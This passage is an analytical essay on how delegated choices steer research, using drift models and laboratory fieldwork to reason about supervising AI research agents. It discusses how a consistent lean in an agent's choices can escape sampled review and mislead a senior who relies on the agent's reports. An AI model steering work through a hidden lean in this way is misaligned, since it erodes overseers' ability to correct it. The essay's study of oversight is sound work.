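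Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the junior goes ahead without asking and the senior may reverse the decision afterwards, at some loss. This is roughly what the low-stakes view recommends. A sensible senior reverses a decision only if leaving it would lose more than reversing it. If every reversal takes three hours and every poor choice loses two, the senior should let each one stand. After a hundred such choices the damage may be large, depending on how they combine.

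### A hundred small choices

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how small choices might add up. In the model, a research program is a point on a line, and it starts at zero, the position the senior intended. Moving right might mean easier tests of honesty, and moving left harder ones. An agent makes 100 choices, each of which moves the program one unit left or right.

If each choice is like the toss of a fair coin, most of the moves cancel. The typical distance from the start is the square root of the number of choices, so after 100 choices it is about 10 units, on either side. Now give the agent a lean, so that it goes right 60% of the time. The average choice then moves the program 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units to the right, and 100 choices move it 20 units on average. That is a mild lean compared with the 86% of the time that analysts went with the option their AI agent favored in a trial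 by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

Random drift grows with the square root of the number of choices, but drift from a consistent lean grows in direct proportion to that number. After 10,000 choices of one unit each, random drift is about 100 units, and drift from a 60 to 40 lean is about 2,000. Over that many choices, even a lean of 50.5 to 49.5 moves the program as far as chance does.

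A reviewer would struggle to see the lean in a sample of ten choices. Such a sample will on average split six to four, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about three times in four. Correcting only the sampled choices would also do little. If the reviewer picks a tenth of the choices at random and cancels their effect, the other ninety still move the program by 90 × 0.2 = 18 units.

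Random checks may also make people work more carefully, because they don't know when somebody is watching. But the chance of a check gives an agent that leans no reason to choose differently, because its choices are defensible and it has nothing to hide from the reviewer.

Correcting the position of the whole program is much more effective. If the senior removes a fraction k of the accumulated drift after each choice, the drift grows until the amount removed equals the 0.2 units added, so it settles at 0.2/k. With k = 0.05, this is 4 units. Chance moves the program about 3 units around that level, but the average stays there however many choices follow. With k = 0.01, the drift settles at 20 units.

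The low-stakes view holds in this model if the senior corrects drift quickly relative to the agent's lean. If a program can tolerate an average drift of 10 units, k must be at least 0.02. The agent can then have a lean, and most of its choices can go unchecked.

In *Low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a related condition for AI systems in general. Decisions are low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of them, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. Developers can then keep retraining the system on the decisions it faces. Let ρ be the largest possible loss from one decision and L the number of decisions made before retraining catches up. Christiano aims to keep the total loss over T decisions on the order of ρL√T, so that the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. He can derive a bound of this kind only for learning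 problems simpler than training a neural network, but expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

Retraining would reduce the lean as well as the drift. If the agent's average push of 0.2 units fell by 5% after each choice, all the pushes would total only 4 units, and the senior could then stop correcting.

Both methods need somebody who can tell where the program ought to be. Christiano assumes a good way of scoring decisions and warns that without understanding, a situation can "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces". In research, the senior's idea of the right position comes partly from the agent's own reports. Suppose that after each choice, this idea moves 5% of the way toward the program's current position, while the senior keeps removing 5% of the drift they can see. The visible drift settles at 0.2/(0.05 + 0.05) = 2 units, which looks better than before, but the real drift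 grows by about 0.1 units per choice, reaching 11 units after 100 choices and 101 after 1,000.

### Models that leave out repair

Older models of organizations did not include correction. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, and multiplied it across the layers of a hierarchy. His evidence included an experiment in which eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl in turn, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90% of instructions reach a manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, leaving 85.5%. An AI agent that divides its task among other agents adds layers of this kind.

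Models that multiply probabilities in this way tend to predict more failure than occurs. Pressman and Wildavsky multiplied the probabilities of the approvals that a US federal program needs. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) notes that their result made it a paradox that any program succeeds. Thirty approvals that are each 95% likely will all come through only 21% of the time, but if the program's managers can ask once more after each refusal, with the same odds, the figure rises to 93%. This supports the low-stakes view, provided that something prompts the second attempt. A refusal prompts one, but a defensible choice about odd transcripts usually doesn't.

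Control over outputs may also survive delegation better than control over behavior. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* used questionnaires from 215 departments and found that control over outputs passed through three levels of hierarchy with little loss, while control over behavior showed almost no consistency between levels. A senior might therefore do better to specify what an agent must achieve than how it should work. As with Parnas's modules, this works best when people have decided in advance how to measure the result.

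### Unequal steps, several directions and shared habits

The 100-choice model makes every step the same size, which understates how much a reviewer can do. Suppose instead that ten of the choices move the program 10 units each and the other ninety move it 1 unit each. A 60/40 lean then produces an average drift of 38 units, and a reviewer who cancels the ten large steps reduces it to 18. The reviewer removes more than half of the drift by checking a tenth of the choices, but has to know which ten to check. Large steps also increase the drift that occurs by chance. With no lean, the typical drift is about 33 units, compared with 10 when every step is 1 unit.

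Placing all choices on a single line is also too simple, because an agent's choice of model and its choice of stopping rule may push a program in unrelated directions. If the 100 choices are spread evenly over 20 such directions, a 60/40 lean moves the program an average of 1 unit along each. The combined distance is √20, or about 4.5 units, compared with 20 units on a single line. Random drift is still about 10 units. Drift from leans is therefore most serious when one habit, such as preferring the cheaper option, affects many kinds of choice in the same way.

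The fair-coin case assumes that the choices are independent, but choices made by copies of one model may not be. SecurityWeek reported on research in which agents built on identical models tended to make identical decisions when given the same prompt. A correlation as weak as 0.1 between each pair of the 100 choices raises the typical drift to √(100 + 9,900 × 0.1), again about 33 units, even if nobody could have predicted its direction.

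There is some evidence of such habits in data analysis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared statistical models built by human analysts and by two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code entered two related measures, a stock and a flow, into the same model, while Codex and the humans kept them separate. Across 174 decisions, no agent's model exactly matched any human's, but the paper describes the agents as empirically consistent. A shared habit of method can leave the results unchanged, in which case it would count as a step of nearly zero in the 100-choice model.

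### When early choices limit later ones

In the 100-choice model, the last choice offers the same two options as the first. Real research programs are more likely to show path dependence, which Puffert's *Path dependence* defines as the dependence of outcomes on the path of previous outcomes rather than simply on current conditions. If an early null result ends the work on honesty training, nobody builds the data sets for a second study, and an easy follow-up is no longer an option.

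The Pólya urn, a standard model, illustrates how small choices can accumulate. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats. Here a red ball stands for a project on honesty training and a blue ball for one on catching lies. Each project makes another of its kind more likely, because the code and the expertise already exist.

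After 100 draws, every number of red draws from 0 to 100 is equally likely. About half the time, one topic gets at least three quarters of the projects. With 100 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of a split that uneven is less than one in a million. If each project counts as one step left or right, the typical distance from the start is 58 steps, compared with 10 for the coin, even though the process has no built-in bias toward either color.

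The order of the choices now matters for review. If the first draw is red, the program will on average end up 34 units toward red. The hundredth draw moves it by one unit. A reviewer with time for only ten choices should therefore look at the first ten, even if they seem no more important than the rest. Waiting is risky because correction can become harder. Pierson (2000) notes in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* that some courses of action are almost impossible to reverse once begun. In terms of the earlier model, k falls as more work depends on a choice, and a fall from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the settled drift from 4 units to 20.

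Research on imitation learning, in which an AI system learns by copying an expert, provides harsher examples. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) considers a learner that has a small probability of making a mistake at each step and cannot get back on track afterwards. If that probability is one in a thousand, the learner spends about five of 100 steps off course on average, compared with 0.1 if it could recover at once. The loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, and the paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this without further assumptions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs cases in which errors grow exponentially. Both results concern worst cases, so they don't show what usually happens to a program that cannot recover.

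Research may be less path-dependent than the urn. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observes that "path dependence" now covers almost any process in which someone can find or claim increasing returns. But research often has diminishing returns. Researchers usually learn less from the thirtieth study of a training method than from the third, which gives the senior a reason to change topics.

Later work can also change what earlier work means. *Revised-Path Dependence* (Bednar, Page and Toole, 2012) models processes in which a current outcome can alter or reinterpret a past one. For example, a laboratory that discovers its test prompts were too easy can reinterpret an old null result and return to honesty training. But in one of the paper's models, where each new outcome overwrites a randomly chosen earlier one, all the outcomes eventually become identical. If agents reinterpret old results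 to fit the newest one, a program's results may come to agree even if the newest one is wrong.

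## Observation and interviews in human laboratories

In the 100-choice model, the outcome depends on how strongly the junior leans and how quickly the senior corrects the drift. Fieldwork in laboratories shows who made which decisions, though it does not measure either quantity. Since the 1970s, sociologists and psychologists have spent months at a time in laboratories, watching people work, recording their meetings and interviewing them. Few set out to study who steers a research program, but their notes contain a good deal about it.

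A junior researcher might steer a project by choosing the question, by deciding which odd results the senior researcher hears about, or by making some follow-up experiments easier than others. The fieldwork documents fairly well how questions are chosen and how ease affects which follow-ups are pursued. It contains much less about odd results that never reach the senior researcher, because observers did most of their counting in meetings, where somebody had already decided which results to present.

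### Who chose the questions in a moth laboratory

*Managing Laboratory Work through Skepticism* (Owen-Smith, 2001) gives an unusually detailed account of control from above. Owen-Smith did fieldwork in a neuroscience laboratory at a leading research university from September 1996 to August 1997, interviewing 16 scientists and observing 23 meetings. The laboratory's 18 active researchers came from nine disciplines and all studied the sense of smell in one species, the tobacco hornworm moth.

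The director, whom Owen-Smith calls Jim, had ample formal authority. He and his deputy, Frank, held the grants that paid for most of the research, and Jim's name went on every paper. But Jim no longer worked at the bench. His researchers worked on three floors of two buildings, and keeping up with nine disciplines would have left him no time for the rest of his job.

A graduate student told Owen-Smith that Jim exerted little control from day to day or even from month to month. Jim hired people and put them on projects, and after that their freedom depended on their position. Jill, a postdoc he had hired to record the activity of nerve cells, generally had to stick to that. Doctoral students received a broad topic and had to narrow it down themselves. Harry, a postdoc with his own fellowship, said he chose his own work and could refuse anything else. Choosing which part of a topic to study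 is a decision about direction, so this laboratory did not divide the work the way plans for AI agents do.

In Owen-Smith's account, Jim could tolerate this freedom because he controlled the premises of his researchers' decisions, meaning their assumptions about which problems and facts deserved attention. He gave few orders. At a compulsory Wednesday morning meeting, he asked people about their work and criticized it, and everyone else in the room learned which topics interested him, which methods he trusted and how much evidence he wanted. He could then leave the choice of problems largely to them, since most of what they chose would suit him. In the 100-choice model, this reduces the lean instead of correcting the drift afterwards.

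Harry showed how far a junior could depart from these premises. After filming wild moths with an infrared camera, he claimed that they search flowers for nectar by tapping them with their tongues. This was awkward for a laboratory that explained the moths' behavior mainly by smell. Jim, sharper with Harry than usual, asked how he knew the movements meant anything. Harry admitted he didn't know and said he was only trying to classify the behavior, but he never withdrew the claim. So a junior could raise a new question before the whole group, though it probably helped that Harry's salary did not depend on Jim.

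Senior scientists don't choose their questions freely either. *New developments in science studies*, Knorr-Cetina's review of six early laboratory studies, describes grant proposals that went through many rounds of revision as scientists and funding agencies negotiated what the problem was.

Interviews about attitudes provide little evidence of who does the imaginative work in a laboratory. Stuart (2019), in *Everyday Scientific Imagination*, studied two systems biology laboratories and found that scientists valued imagination more the further they had advanced in their careers, mainly because they thought it helped solve problems. Senior scientists may do more of the imaginative work, or they may only think more highly of it.

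### One choice of dye, two outcomes

Jim also intervened in what looked like implementation. Several people in the laboratory traced connections in the moth's brain by pushing dye through the tiny hairs on an antenna and checking under a microscope where it ended up. They had two dyes. Cobalt was standard and well understood, but took about six days to spread. Dextrane was faster, but the laboratory knew less about how it behaved in living tissue.

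At one meeting, Frank said that work by Nicki, an undergraduate, deserved to be pushed forward. He did not mention the dye. Patrick, a postdoc, asked whether they had used dextrane, and Frank said yes, but that the method hadn't worked yet. Jim suggested going back to cobalt. Frank replied that cobalt was slow and unpleasant to use and that Nicki was building on earlier work. Jim said no more, and Nicki carried on with dextrane.

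Several weeks later, a graduate student, Caitlin, showed images she had made with dextrane. Jim asked what had happened with the cobalt. Caitlin gave much the same reason as Frank, that dextrane saved days, but this time Jim kept pressing. He said the two dyes were suited to different questions. The group wanted to know what was connected to a single small structure in the brain, and nobody knew whether dextrane leaked out of that structure. Soon afterwards, Caitlin switched to cobalt.

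This episode can be used to support both views of implementation. The choice of dye affected which question the experiment could answer, as the second view would predict. Jim noticed this and had the choice changed, as the first view would predict. But he had it changed for only one of the two projects, and he learned about the dye in Nicki's project only because Patrick asked.

Owen-Smith attributes the different outcomes to status. Nicki's project may instead have suited dextrane better, since Jim said that the dyes answered different questions. Still, status seems to have mattered in general. Owen-Smith counted 249 exchanges in which somebody criticized or redirected a piece of work, or about eleven per meeting. The criticism went from a higher-status scientist to a lower-status one in 162 of them, and the other way in only 39. The other 48 were between people of similar standing. Juniors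 strongly resisted in 22 of the 162.

Postdocs' responses also varied with their standing. When Jim asked Harry about a suspicious pattern in a chemical measurement, Harry said that an expert might object but that the data looked good to him. Walter, whom colleagues regarded as a star, argued briefly and then accepted Jim's point. Jill simply agreed that she would have to be careful.

Owen-Smith concludes that people judged a finding more by what they expected of the person presenting it than by the presentation itself. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that a senior investigates less as a junior becomes more competent. It also means the people with the most freedom to change a program's direction were among those whose choices got the least scrutiny.

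Who got checked depended on more than status. When Brent, a visiting full professor, came to the laboratory to learn a new technique, the scientist who knew it best watched his first experiments closely. A laboratory would want something closer to this for an AI agent, because a good record on one kind of task may be little evidence of how the agent will do on the next.

The moth laboratory may have been unusual. Its members told Owen-Smith that it was larger and better funded than most, and Owen-Smith acknowledged that without a second laboratory for comparison, nobody could say how typical its meetings were.

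### What meetings did with unexpected results

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at a US university, following 19 research projects, for the work reported in *How scientists think*. He interviewed scientists before they presented their results at laboratory meetings, recorded the meetings, and interviewed the scientists again afterwards.

One of the projects led to a discovery during a meeting. A postdoc had decided to study how certain immune cells cause an autoimmune disease. One type of cell causes disease in the heart and another in the joints. The postdoc expected to find each type only in the organ it damages, but both types turned up in both places.

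The director asked how this could happen, and the postdoc didn't know. The director then asked, more narrowly, what the two types had in common that let them into the heart. The postdoc remembered a colleague's experiments and suggested a shared chemical feature. Others built on this, and the group replaced one assumed mechanism with two, one that lets the cells into an organ and another that starts the disease there.

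In this case the postdoc chose the question, ran the experiment and reported the odd result, while the director's questions helped turn it into a theory. It would be hard to say which of them set the direction that followed, even by asking the postdoc. When Dunbar asked one week, one month, three months and nine months later how the discovery had come about, the postdoc never recalled that the group had worked out the explanation together. This is a reason to trust recordings more than interviews, and to be careful with contribution statements that authors write after a project has ended.

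Unexpected results were common. Dunbar and Lisa Baker, a graduate student, analyzed four meetings of the same laboratory and found 22 results that the scientists had expected, 18 that they had not, and 30 from exploratory experiments with no prediction. The group had 176 exchanges about the unexpected results, or nearly ten for each, compared with about one for each expected result. Ten of the unexpected results contradicted the scientists' predictions, and eight of those ten led to new hypotheses.

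*Sources of scientific creativity* reports observations at a public research institute in Korea, including 67 group exchanges about unexpected findings and 21 about exploratory ones. In 23 of the 67, more than two scientists agreed with each other.

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analyzed a larger set of meetings that Dunbar had attended. The set included 165 experiments and 417 results from 12 meetings of three molecular biology laboratories. More than half of the results, 223, went against the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed the method, such as a wrong temperature, for 196 of these. They offered a theoretical explanation for only 27, or 12%.

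The scientists followed up 154 of the 223 unexpected results with further experiments, and the unexpected result appeared again in 84 cases. They now gave a theoretical explanation for 51 of those 84 (61%).

Blaming the method at first was reasonable, because experiments often go wrong. But it gives a lot of influence to whoever decides what to repeat. Scientists will probably attribute an unexpected result to a technical problem if nobody repeats it, but they may well change the theory if it appears again. The difference between 12% and 61% may overstate the effect of repetition, since scientists might have repeated the more believable results. Fugelsang and colleagues also didn't report whether junior or senior scientists decided what to repeat.

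Dunbar found that people tended to ignore an unexpected result if it came early in a project and contradicted only a minor assumption they had made to get the experiment working. They paid attention to early results that contradicted a central assumption of the field, and to unexpected results of either kind later on. Dunbar gave no counts for this pattern. If it holds generally, it is a problem for research programs that resemble a Pólya urn, where the first few draws have the most influence. People would be most likely to overlook small anomalies in early experiments, which might be among the most important.

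Meetings also corrected juniors' interpretations. In an HIV laboratory, a postdoc drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings, and colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. This is good evidence that review can work for interpretation, but the colleagues were working from the findings that the postdoc had chosen to show them.

### What happened before the meeting

Somebody has to turn events at the bench into numbers and pictures before a result reaches a meeting. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described how this happened at the Salk Institute. *writing and laboratories* recounts that a large notebook lay on every bench, and that technicians filled sheets of paper with figures, labeled test tubes and penciled numbers on the fur of rats. According to Knorr-Cetina's review, Latour and Woolgar also recorded a conversation in which scientists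 negotiated what they would accept as evidence against an effect on behavior. That conversation therefore partly determined whether the laboratory had a negative result.

Latour and Woolgar sorted scientific statements into five types, from open speculation to facts that everybody takes for granted. They argued that much of a laboratory's work goes into removing the qualifications from a statement so that it moves up this scale. A senior researcher who hears a statement near the top of the scale does not hear about the choices behind it.

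Bench work involves many choices because it often fails. In their laboratory ethnography *The Cycle of Doubt*, Woo and Walsh (2025) describe producing data as full of failures that appear in unexpected ways and force scientists to make a series of decisions about how to recover. Their sources for this include Barley and Bechky's 1994 study of technicians.

A senior scientist can't settle these decisions in advance. Peterson (2016), citing Delamont and Atkinson, writes that the skill of making an experiment succeed cannot be fully written down or separated from practice. Owen-Smith, citing Shapin (1989), notes that unwritten knowledge can make a technician powerful and hard to replace. This varies between laboratories. The moth laboratory went without a technician for several months when its only one, Beth, fell ill, and made no effort to fill the post.

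A junior therefore has many chances to filter out an odd result. It is unclear how often juniors do this, because an observer would have to compare what happened at the bench with what people later showed in the meeting. Dunbar considered using laboratory notebooks but found that meetings gave a more accurate picture of how ideas developed. That is probably true, but an observer at a meeting is unlikely to learn about results that nobody mentioned.

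The moth laboratory nearly overlooked an important result. Patrick was spending much of a presentation on recordings of how nerve cells responded to chemicals. Jim, his senior, grew restless and interrupted to say that the important point lay in Patrick's other data, images which implied that the receptors connected to the brain separately. Patrick had passed over these quickly, and he now changed the subject of his talk. Jim could recognize the result's importance only because Patrick had shown the images.

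### Follow-ups that cost less

Baker and Dunbar (1996), in *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science*, analyzed part of one meeting of an immunology laboratory at a Canadian university. A graduate student, Ellen, wanted to see which cells in a tissue sample a DNA probe would stick to. The technique had not yet worked for her on chemically preserved tissue, and she proposed trying fresh frozen tissue as well.

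The head of the laboratory questioned whether Ellen should put a huge effort into the frozen samples. Frozen tissue was harder to work with, and a laboratory that the head admired got good results with preserved tissue. The head admitted that preferring preserved tissue was partly bias. Ellen replied, "I have the tissues." The head then asked whether most of the work was already done, and by the end of the discussion Ellen was going ahead with both kinds of tissue.

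Ellen had already obtained the tissue, which made one follow-up easy and weakened the main argument against it. There is no sign that she did this to get her way. Each experiment also took five or six weeks to produce a result, so it made sense to try several variations at once.

The head was firmer about a set of cells that already gave a known signal. Ellen had planned to leave them out and concentrate on the animal tissue, but the head said they were the minimum the experiment needed. Without them, a blank result could mean either that her hypothesis was wrong or that the technique had failed again. The choice on which the head gave way mainly affected Ellen's workload, while this one determined what a blank result would mean. This distinction is close to the test of whether a choice changes what researchers study next, and the head applied it without being told which of Ellen's many choices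 mattered.

Knorr-Cetina (1981) made a more general argument about such choices in *The Manufacture of Knowledge*, an anthropological study of the laboratory. The book is based on a year of observation, from October 1976 to October 1977, at a government-financed research center in Berkeley, California, where the scientists studied plant proteins. In Knorr-Cetina's later summary of the argument, a scientific result is the product of a chain of selections, each of which scientists can make only by reference to other selections. Choosing between a filter and a centrifuge, for example, can turn into a question about speed, saving energy or who has access to the machine. Earlier selections then become the tools, methods and accepted facts with which the next experiment starts.

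People in these laboratories used whatever was at hand, such as a working instrument, chemicals in stock or a colleague who knew a technique. They also changed their criteria as they worked. In one of Knorr-Cetina's examples, scientists started a project because it promised to save energy, but the cost of the chemicals they used never bothered them. This looks like a small case of drift, because they applied the project's stated purpose, economy, to energy but not to chemicals, without ever deciding to abandon it.

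Dunbar's recordings contain similar cases. Earlier researchers had studied the disease in rabbits, but the postdoc who found immune cells in the wrong organs worked on hamsters because the laboratory already used them and had hamster facilities that few others had. Existing work also made some ideas easier to think of. When scientists compared their problem with a specific earlier case in the same organism, the case came from their own laboratory 22 times out of 31.

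The hamster case also shows that choosing what is convenient can help a research program, since the postdoc made a discovery by using equipment that rivals lacked. Knorr-Cetina notes that observers of laboratories have tended to see local accidents as a source of new knowledge. A senior researcher who insisted on the planned experiment, however inconvenient, would prevent some drift but probably also some discoveries.

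Researchers' attraction to easy follow-ups is therefore well documented, but it is less clear that juniors determine which follow-ups are easy. Ellen had her own tissue, but a laboratory's animals and large instruments usually result from decisions its head made years earlier. Knorr-Cetina also described scientists in general and did not compare juniors' influence with seniors'.

None of this fieldwork shows what a program would have done if someone had chosen differently. An observer can see Ellen try frozen tissue but cannot see what the same laboratory would have done if the freezer had been empty. Knorr-Cetina argued that scientists in different circumstances would be unlikely to produce the same result in the same way. That is plausible, but two laboratories can work in different ways and still reach the same conclusion about what to study next.

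### The choice of laboratories and observers

The early studies covered few places. Besides the laboratories in Berkeley and La Jolla, Knorr-Cetina's review includes another brain science laboratory, two cell biology laboratories in Britain and Germany, a group of chemists who studied liquids that don't mix, and a group of ecologists who studied reproduction in mammals. Observers often chose sites based on access. Knorr-Cetina chose the Berkeley laboratory because its members were willing to tolerate an observer. Dunbar picked laboratories with a reputation for innovative research, so their members may have been better than average at noticing unexpected results in meetings.

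Most of the detailed observations are also decades old and come from sciences in which people handle cells, animals or chemicals. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn point out that Dunbar's work concentrated on molecular biology and on regular group meetings. They add that other research has found that scientists respond to anomalies in many ways, including ignoring them completely. None of the laboratories described here trained machine-learning models. In a machine-learning group, an experiment may take an hour instead of six weeks, so a senior researcher could ask for a second version before deciding what to do next.

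Another concern is that many of the sociologists wanted to show that scientists construct facts through contingent, local decisions and do not just describe nature. Someone with that aim will tend to write down decisions. A comment titled *Science as Culture* objects that practicing scientists are almost entirely absent from this kind of research, and largely blames its relativist approach. The sociologists also disagreed among themselves. Button's *A tale of two laboratories* argues that readers wrongly treat Michael Lynch's laboratory study as equivalent to Latour and Woolgar's, when it implicitly questions their theory of knowledge.

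Dunbar and Baker were psychologists interested in how scientists reason and had no stake in that dispute, so their work is a useful check. They too found that theory left much of an experiment undecided. In Ellen's meeting, the group weighed whether a design would be interpretable, whether it was likely to work, how much effort it would take and whether other scientists would accept it. Bias is a less likely explanation when people with such different aims report the same thing. They agree that there are many practical choices, but this agreement doesn't extend to how far those choices shift a research program.

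### Agents in place of junior researchers

Jim relied on questioning people because he had no practical way to check their work at the bench. He would have needed the same skills, the same equipment and a great deal of time. A senior researcher can check an AI agent's analysis more easily, because rerunning it doesn't require bench skills such as moth dissection.

The senior's attention is still limited. In the 12 meetings that Fugelsang and colleagues analyzed, groups of about ten people discussed an average of 35 results per meeting, 19 of which contradicted a prediction. Agents can produce results much faster than these groups discussed them.

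Agents may also be worse at reviewing one another. Dunbar thought that group reasoning worked partly because members of a laboratory had overlapping backgrounds but slightly different knowledge, so they drew different conclusions from the same data. Patrick, who used related methods, asked about the dye that Frank had left out. Several copies of one model would have the same knowledge, so they might all fail to ask such a question.

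Human juniors sometimes resist correction, which can be useful. When Frank defended dextrane, Jim learned that cobalt took six days and that other researchers had already tried something similar. Jill accepted a criticism at once, so Jim learned nothing about whether it was right. An agent that always responded as Jill did would be easy to redirect, even for a senior who had misunderstood the experiment.

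## What contribution records and surveys show

Owen-Smith learned a great deal about one laboratory in a year, whereas contribution statements cover hundreds of thousands of papers. In these statements, a paper's authors list who did what. Biomedical journals introduced them in the late 1990s to make credit fairer and to show who was responsible for each part of the work. They are the largest source of data on who steers research, although the journals didn't introduce them for that purpose.

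### From free text to fourteen roles

At first, each journal had its own form. For *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (2016), Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues collected contribution statements from the journals of the Public Library of Science (PLOS) and found 20,667 different labels. Some differed only in wording, such as "writing the paper" and "writing the manuscript".

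Medical journals and standards organizations set up a common list of 14 contributor roles in 2015, called the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT (Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto, 2021, *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy*). Conceptualization covers forming the research goals, Methodology designing the methods, and Investigation doing the experiments. Other roles include Software, Data curation, Formal analysis and Supervision. An author can have several roles and can share a role with other authors.

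CRediT is now common. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) cites a finding by Allen and colleagues that 22.5% of the 2024 publications with full text in a prominent database used it, or about 850,000 papers. But contribution statements of any kind are still rare in data visualization and human-computer interaction, the two computing fields the paper examines. Most of the evidence comes from biology and medicine.

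*CRediT taxonomy*, a short guide, translates an older contribution statement into the new roles. In the original, two authors "conceived and performed experiments", while a third, A.B., was one of three people who provided expertise and feedback. The new version lists A.B. under Methodology with the first two. The same work now counts as helping to design the study, so whether somebody is considered a designer depends partly on the form used to record contributions.

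### Who gets credit for conceiving a study

Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues analyzed 87,002 papers that seven PLOS journals published between 2008 and 2013. They linked the papers to a publication database to estimate how long each author had been publishing. Most statements used the same five categories:

| Contribution | Share of all authors listed | Average years since first publication |
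|---|---|---|
| Conceived and designed the experiments | 45.6% | 13.2 |
| Contributed reagents, materials or analysis tools | 34.8% | 12.7 |
| Wrote the paper | 45.5% | 12.6 |
| Analyzed the data | 50.6% | 10.5 |
| Performed the experiments | 49.3% | 6.8 |

On average, the people who performed experiments had been publishing for about half as long as the people who conceived and designed them. Authors in their first seven years were more likely to perform experiments than to do anything else on the list. From about the fourteenth year, authors were less likely to perform experiments than to do anything else on the list.

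This looks like the division of labor in plans for AI agents, but the roles overlapped a lot. The average paper had about seven authors, three of whom had helped conceive and design the experiments. Few laboratories have three heads, so many of these people were probably juniors or outside collaborators.

Author order roughly indicates how much junior researchers took part. In biology, the first author is usually the person who did most of the experimental work, often a student or postdoc, and the last author is the head of the laboratory. In every discipline, first authors contributed to more than 82% of the tasks on average, and last authors to between 60% and 68%.

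These averages cover all five categories, so they don't show how many first authors both conceived and performed the experiments. If 82% of first authors had made each kind of contribution, at least 64% would have done both, since only 18% would have skipped each one. The real figure may differ, because first authors probably skipped some tasks more often than others. For last authors, the average would be 60% if they all conceived the study, supplied materials and wrote the paper, but left the experiments and analysis to others. The age differences suggest that many did roughly this.

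In biomedical research and clinical medicine, between 27% and 29% of authors made only one kind of contribution. Across all fields, that contribution was most likely to be performing experiments. Under the usual plans, an AI agent would be more like the authors who only performed experiments than like a typical first author.

Data analysis fits the split less well. Researchers largely gave up experiments as they grew older, but analysis remained common throughout their careers. Larivière and colleagues note that analysis gives people an intimate knowledge of the data and is often where they discover flaws. A senior researcher who reads only an agent's summary has given up analysis that many senior scientists still do.

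Author order is also an unreliable guide outside biology. According to a summary by the research group U-CHASS (2026), González-Salmón and colleagues analyzed hundreds of thousands of articles with CRediT roles and found substantial differences between disciplines. They warned that an author's position alone may misrepresent who deserves credit.

### One category for two decisions

The PLOS category "conceived and designed the experiments" combines choosing a question with designing the experiment to answer it, which plans for AI agents try to separate. In the honesty experiment, a lab head who chose the question and a student who chose the model and test prompts could both truthfully claim this category. Someone using the PLOS data can't distinguish this student from one who thought of the question.

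CRediT is better in this respect, because the head could claim Conceptualization and the student Methodology. But researchers may combine the roles again when they study the statements. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) uses 117,211 papers from a journal that has consistently published CRediT roles since 2018, which allows a comparison of teams before and after ChatGPT's release. Its main analysis groups the 14 roles into broader ones, although an appendix reports them separately. Such data can show whether people's roles changed once they had AI tools. They are less useful for learning what the AI decided, since a scientist who had ChatGPT write the code would presumably still claim Software.

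Even the full list is too coarse to describe most of the eight choices in the honesty experiment. Writing the test prompts would probably count as Methodology, and deciding what to do with odd transcripts as Formal analysis or Data curation. These labels would not show what the student decided, and the scheme OpenAI used to sort its agents' output has the same limitation.

### Credit as a negotiated result

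Authors write their own contribution statements and have a stake in the wording. Larivière and colleagues compare "conceived and designed" to an intellectual seal, a claim to have fathered the discovery. A lab head who suggested the general topic years ago may claim that credit, and a generous one may give it to a student who needs a job. These practices would bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is more common.

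In *Authorship and contribution disclosures* (2017), Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler examined how well contribution statements work. They compared the statements with author order in over 12,000 articles and surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors. *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* (2017), a summary from Georgia Tech, reports that the statements and author order often didn't match. The University of Passau's *Whose name comes first* adds that guessing contributions from author order is more error-prone for larger teams.

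Sauermann and Haeussler also found that the statements give little information about how much effort each person made or how important each contribution was. Somebody who spent a year designing a study and somebody who made one suggestion at a meeting can have the same entry. This is a particular problem for studying research direction, because one suggestion may be enough to change a project's direction. In the survey, only a minority of respondents found the statements more useful than author order. Junior researchers cared more than senior ones about how teams discussed and wrote the statements.

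Some listed authors did very little. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pools 15 surveys in which 5,111 researchers described their co-authors' contributions to a paper. Judged by medical journals' criteria, the answers indicated honorary authorship, meaning unearned credit, 51% of the time. Earlier studies that Larivière and colleagues cite put it at 18% to 19% of biomedical articles, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. *Beyond authorship* (2025) looks for the same problem in PLOS ONE by checking authors' stated contributions against the criteria.

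Some people who contributed a lot are missing from the data. The earlier studies found unlisted contributors, or ghost authors, in 8% to 11% of articles. The medical journals' guidelines also exclude people who gave only technical help. A technician who made dozens of small choices at the bench may therefore not appear, so people who only implement look rarer than they are.

### What laboratory heads reported

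A questionnaire can cover direction and implementation separately. Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2015), in *Organizational design of University laboratories*, used one to study Japanese bioscience laboratories. Their earlier draft, *Adaptating Organization in Science* (2013), describes the survey in detail. In 2010 they wrote to 900 professors who ran biology laboratories, and 396 replied.

The questionnaire divided research into six tasks: choosing a subject, forming a hypothesis, planning the experiment, carrying it out, analyzing the data and writing the paper. For each task, the professors said whether they, their junior researchers and their PhD students had no role, a supporting role or a leading role. Shibayama and colleagues focused on the 309 laboratories that had at least one junior researcher and one PhD student.

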